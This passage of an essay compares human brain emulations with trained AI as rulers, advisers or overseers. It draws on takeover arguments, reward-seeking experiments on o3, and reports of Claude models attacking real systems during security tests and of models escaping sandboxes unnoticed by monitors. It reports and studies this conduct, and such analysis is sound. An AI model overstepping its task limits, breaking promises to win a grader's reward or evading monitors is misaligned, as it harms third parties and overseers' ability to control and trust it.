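| What people can know in advance | One life history, plus what they know about humans in general | Results of huge numbers of tests on the system itself |
| Self-interest | Wants comfort, status and survival | Has no evolved need for these, though training can produce similar drives |
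| Unfamiliar conditions | Human reactions, in a life no human has led | May fail in ways no human would |
| Inspection and correction | Complete recordings that few could interpret; resists changes to its values | Complete recordings, partly understood; developers retrain it routinely |
| Moral limits on testing | Possibly as strict as for a living person | Less certain |

### What evolution and training reward

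A copied human would have familiar motives. Most people want love, friendship and play, and most feel guilty when they hurt someone. Thousands of years of history show how people with such motives behave, including how badly, and no trained AI has a record that long.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, thinks human history should worry us more than AI training. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), which he presents as a rough note, he argues that evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it. Upbringing still rewards some subtle selfishness, because parents and teachers cannot read a child's thoughts or watch all day. AI developers can choose what to reward and monitor a model almost constantly during training. They also reward kindness and honesty far more often than any upbringing could. Davidson finds today's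 models more patient, honest and selfless than people, and thinks their training explains it.

This leaves out that people also evolved to feel pity and a sense of fairness. On LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, a commenter asked why people so often offer an even split in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Fear of rejection may explain some of the generosity, but so may pity and fairness. Another commenter cited an experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other. GPT-3.5, an early language model, cooperated about 65 percent of the time and people 37 percent. But the model had no use for the winnings, unlike the students who broke their own rule in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment.

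Davidson himself has doubts about newer training methods. Developers are running out of human writing, so models learn more from automated tasks such as programming, where software scores the result. This training rewards drives like making progress every minute and ignoring anything irrelevant to the task, which suit a programmer better than a ruler. He suggests training AI programmers in a virtual company, where they would deal with colleagues and customers and sometimes earn rewards for treating them well.

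### Taking power and receiving it

Davidson compares humans and AI systems that have already taken over the world. Anyone who would do that is probably worse than average, and how much worse depends on how widely the candidates vary. If goodness follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the candidates below a threshold t have an average of

μ − σ × φ(a) ÷ Φ(a), where a = (t − μ) ÷ σ

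Suppose goodness follows a bell curve, and humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems might average 1 because of their training, but with a standard deviation of 3, because people know much less about what an AI will value. If only candidates below −1 would seize power, the humans who did so would average −1.5 and the AI systems −2.8. AI systems would then be better than humans on average, but those that seized power would be worse than the humans who did.

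Davidson draws such a graph, then gives reasons not to rely on it. He argues that whether a mind seizes power depends more on its respect for law and other people's freedom than on its final aims, so an AI that took over might still have fairly good aims. Humans who seized power would probably be self-obsessed and callous, and some would be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks less likely in an AI. Overall he leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse.

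Critics on LessWrong replied that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction, which leaves no chance of recovery. One argued that once people's physical needs are met, most of their desires involve other people, whether they want to be loved or feared, so a human ruler would have a reason to keep others alive. Another commenter doubted this, because a ruler with absolute power could replace people with AI companions who were funnier, friendlier and more attractive. Neither view has been tested, because nobody has ever had that much power.

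People might instead choose an emulation to hold office. If selectors accepted only candidates above +1 on the same scale, the humans would average 1.5 and the AI systems 3.4. The wide spread for AI makes a takeover more frightening, but it makes AI more attractive here because good selectors have more to gain from choosing well. Their tests would have to measure what a candidate values rather than how well it behaves for examiners. The spread also reflects people's ignorance about AI in general, and if every model a company trains has the same flaw, testing more of them will not turn up a good one.

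### A servant or a ruler

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI can be safe without being fit to rule. He accepts that an AI free to reshape the whole future would need almost exactly the right values, and that current methods probably cannot supply them. But developers could instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power. Its motives could be quite strange, as long as they led to safe behaviour in the situations it met. Similarly, image-recognition programs make mistakes no person would make, yet many are reliable enough to use.

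In Carlsmith's framework, the danger an AI poses depends on how satisfied it is with its permitted options, how strongly it objects to breaking the rules, how much it fears failure, and how much it wants power. A copy of a decent woman would probably object strongly to breaking the rules. But Carlsmith also wants an AI to accept being shut down or having its values changed, and he notes that people generally resist death and brainwashing. Shulman's volunteers might accept deletion, but people devoted to a cause would be unlikely to let someone remove that devotion. A copied human is therefore better suited to a role that calls for independent judgement than to one that requires accepting correction.

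Sometimes the public needs that independence, such as when an officer refuses to fire on a crowd. Developers could also train an AI to refuse, but whoever controlled the training could remove the refusal.

Carlsmith admits that strange motives make it harder to predict how an AI will act in new situations. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in an AI smarter than people. A commenter on LessWrong pointed to networks that learned the wrong goal, such as one that identified rulers in medical images instead of tumours. Carlsmith replies to pessimists in general that if they learn from AI's failures, they should also learn from the many times models behave well in situations their training did not cover. When models do misbehave, he says, they mostly pursue aims people can recognise, such as finishing the task.

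### When Claude reached the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were taking security tests in which they had to find a secret hidden on a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation.

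Anthropic's investigators then did to Claude much of what Shulman had proposed for emulations. They restarted the model from chosen moments, changed the evidence it saw, and watched what it did. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh instances that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to judge that the internet was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The investigators found no sign that it had tried to hide anything or had pursued a goal beyond the task.

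The other models behaved somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In reruns, it attacked much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised it was on the real internet, but in most reruns it kept going.

Mythos 5 seems to have used the possibility that it was in a simulation as an excuse to continue. A copied human might do the same, which complicates Hanson's expectation that emulations would behave especially well whenever they suspected a test.

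The incidents also show that a clean record can be weak evidence of trustworthiness. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the seven runs that made up these incidents, or about one in 69 million. But when researchers recreated part of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time. The behaviour was rare because the model seldom had the opportunity, and most people's clean records have the same weakness. Tests before release had missed the behaviour because nobody had tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. People testing an emulation could also fail to try the situations in which it would cause harm.

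Two newer Claude models took such actions about 30 percent of the time. Not all models from other companies have improved in this way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that a newer OpenAI model attacked targets outside its task more often than its predecessors. In a separate analysis of security tests, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear link between cheating and ability.

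These tests had no human comparison group. Professional security testers risk prosecution if they attack the wrong company, and nobody has measured what they would do without that risk. Mythos 5 behaved like an official who will break any rule to complete an assignment. The models' fault differs from the vanity and cruelty that people fear in a ruler, but it could still be disastrous in high office, especially if the assignment was bad.

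### Good behaviour for the wrong reasons

Selectors also need to know why a candidate behaves well. During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and one that tries to get a high score from the grader will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell these two motives apart in a trained model.

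The researchers took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy of each snapshot learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing a task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

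| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late snapshot, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. This shows that good behaviour in training can come from a motive nobody intended. The figures do not show how released models behave, because the snapshots had no safety training and the trend varied between tasks.

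Like a trained AI, a person may behave well for approval. Researchers can test an AI for this by giving two copies different beliefs about their examiners and comparing how the copies behave. To run the same test on an emulation, they would have to deceive it thoroughly or edit a person's beliefs.

### Which mind people could read and correct

Engineers could record everything that happened inside an emulation or a trained AI, since both would be software, but the recordings would be hard to understand. A trained AI's recording would be easier to understand because researchers have studied such systems for years. Current models also write out much of their reasoning in words, while an emulation would think in simulated neurons and produce no transcript.

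AI is losing some of this advantage. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier result was on problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

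AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the attempts it made. For earlier models the figure was below 15 percent. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so the share of all runs in which it escaped unnoticed was

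(1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 16 percent

The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. In a personal note about an earlier AISI report, Taylor wrote that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave and find hidden goals that researchers have planted in them, but expected both to become harder as models improve. Trained AI is becoming more like a human mind in that more of its thinking happens out of sight, but this does not make an emulation any easier to read.

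Developers can correct an AI by retraining it, and can keep its learned settings fixed while it works. A commenter on LessWrong thought such a "static mind" could hold office without power corrupting it. Fixed settings help, but what a model reads during a long task can still change how it behaves, as earlier context seems to have done with Mythos 5. An emulation would be harder to keep fixed, because a brain must change to form lasting memories.

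Emulations would also be harder to study because of the moral objections to testing them. Anthropic's investigators could restart Claude in the middle of an attack as often as they liked. A trained AI may have interests that matter too, but the case for protecting a faithful copy of a person is much stronger.

### An AI that imitates one person

Developers could also train an AI to imitate one person, as Wyeth proposes, without scanning that person's brain. The imitation would be far cheaper than an emulation, and the original person would still be alive, so examiners could give them both the same new dilemmas every week and compare their answers.

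A program trained to imitate a kind woman might match her behaviour without sharing her motives. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 of her decisions, and in all but ten of them kindness and concern for her reputation would lead to the same action. A program that cared only about reputation would match her 99.9 percent of the time. More data of the same sort would not help, because the two motives can be told apart only when they conflict. If the program ruled people who could not criticise it, such conflicts would come up constantly.

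The o3 results are the closest evidence that this could happen, although nobody trained o3 to imitate a particular person. A faithful emulation has an advantage because it would copy the processes that made the woman kind as well as the actions they produced. But if she had cared only about her reputation, her emulation would too.

Some commenters on LessWrong had a similar argument about Claude. One described its niceness as a role played by an underlying system, and warned that the system might not share the character's values. Another answered that someone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that person. According to a third comment, taking over the world may be so unlike anything in the record that past behaviour is no guide. If a woman never held great power, an imitation of her and an emulation of her would both have the same gap in their records.

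### Emulations as advisers or overseers

Emulations might be more useful in a smaller role, advising officials or checking the work of AI systems without holding supreme power. A mistake would do less damage, and others could ignore the emulation or replace it. The main obstacle is cost. If an emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run and thinks no more than five times as fast as a human, the equivalent of one hour of human thinking would cost at least $8,000. If an experienced professional charges $200 an hour, the emulation costs at least 40 times as much. If a large AI model needs 8 to 16 chips, the 20,000 chips for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model instead.

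Anthropic's search gives an idea of how much work an overseer might face. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and Claude did the reviewing. At ten minutes each, the reading alone would take

9.2 million × 10 minutes ≈ 1.5 million hours ≈ 175 years

One emulation working around the clock at five times human speed would need 35 years to do the work, at a cost of about $12 billion. A large enough team of people paid $200 an hour could do the same work for about $300 million. Realistically, emulations could review only the hardest cases. Reviewing a thousand of these, at an hour each, would cost $8 million with emulations, but living experts with AI tools could do it for $200,000.

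Developers might cut costs by training a smaller network to reproduce the emulation's behaviour. This network might reproduce the next few seconds of a conversation, but how a person's opinions change over months would be much harder to capture. The smaller network would also be an imitation, so examiners could no longer assume that it had the original's motives.

An emulated overseer would be most valuable if it noticed things an AI monitor missed. Anthropic found that a monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed an attack, because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. The same text might persuade a human reader, so the emulation would be a better check if it examined the AI's actions before reading its explanation.

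Advisers can also gain great power without holding office. A president who always followed an emulation's advice would in effect have handed the decisions to the emulation, and might not notice. Consulting emulations of several people who disagree would reduce this danger but cost several times as much.

Researchers might also study an emulation as a working example of human values when they train other AI. They have easier ways to do this, since models already learn about human values from human writing, and living people can answer questions. An emulation could add evidence about how one person's views would develop over centuries of reflection, but that development would be especially hard to reproduce faithfully.

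Emulations would be easiest to justify in jobs like treaty inspection. A trained AI could forget military secrets as easily as an emulation could, but two hostile states might each suspect the other of secretly making the AI loyal to its side. They might agree more easily on a person whose life both had investigated, provided they could also agree on who would scan that person's brain.
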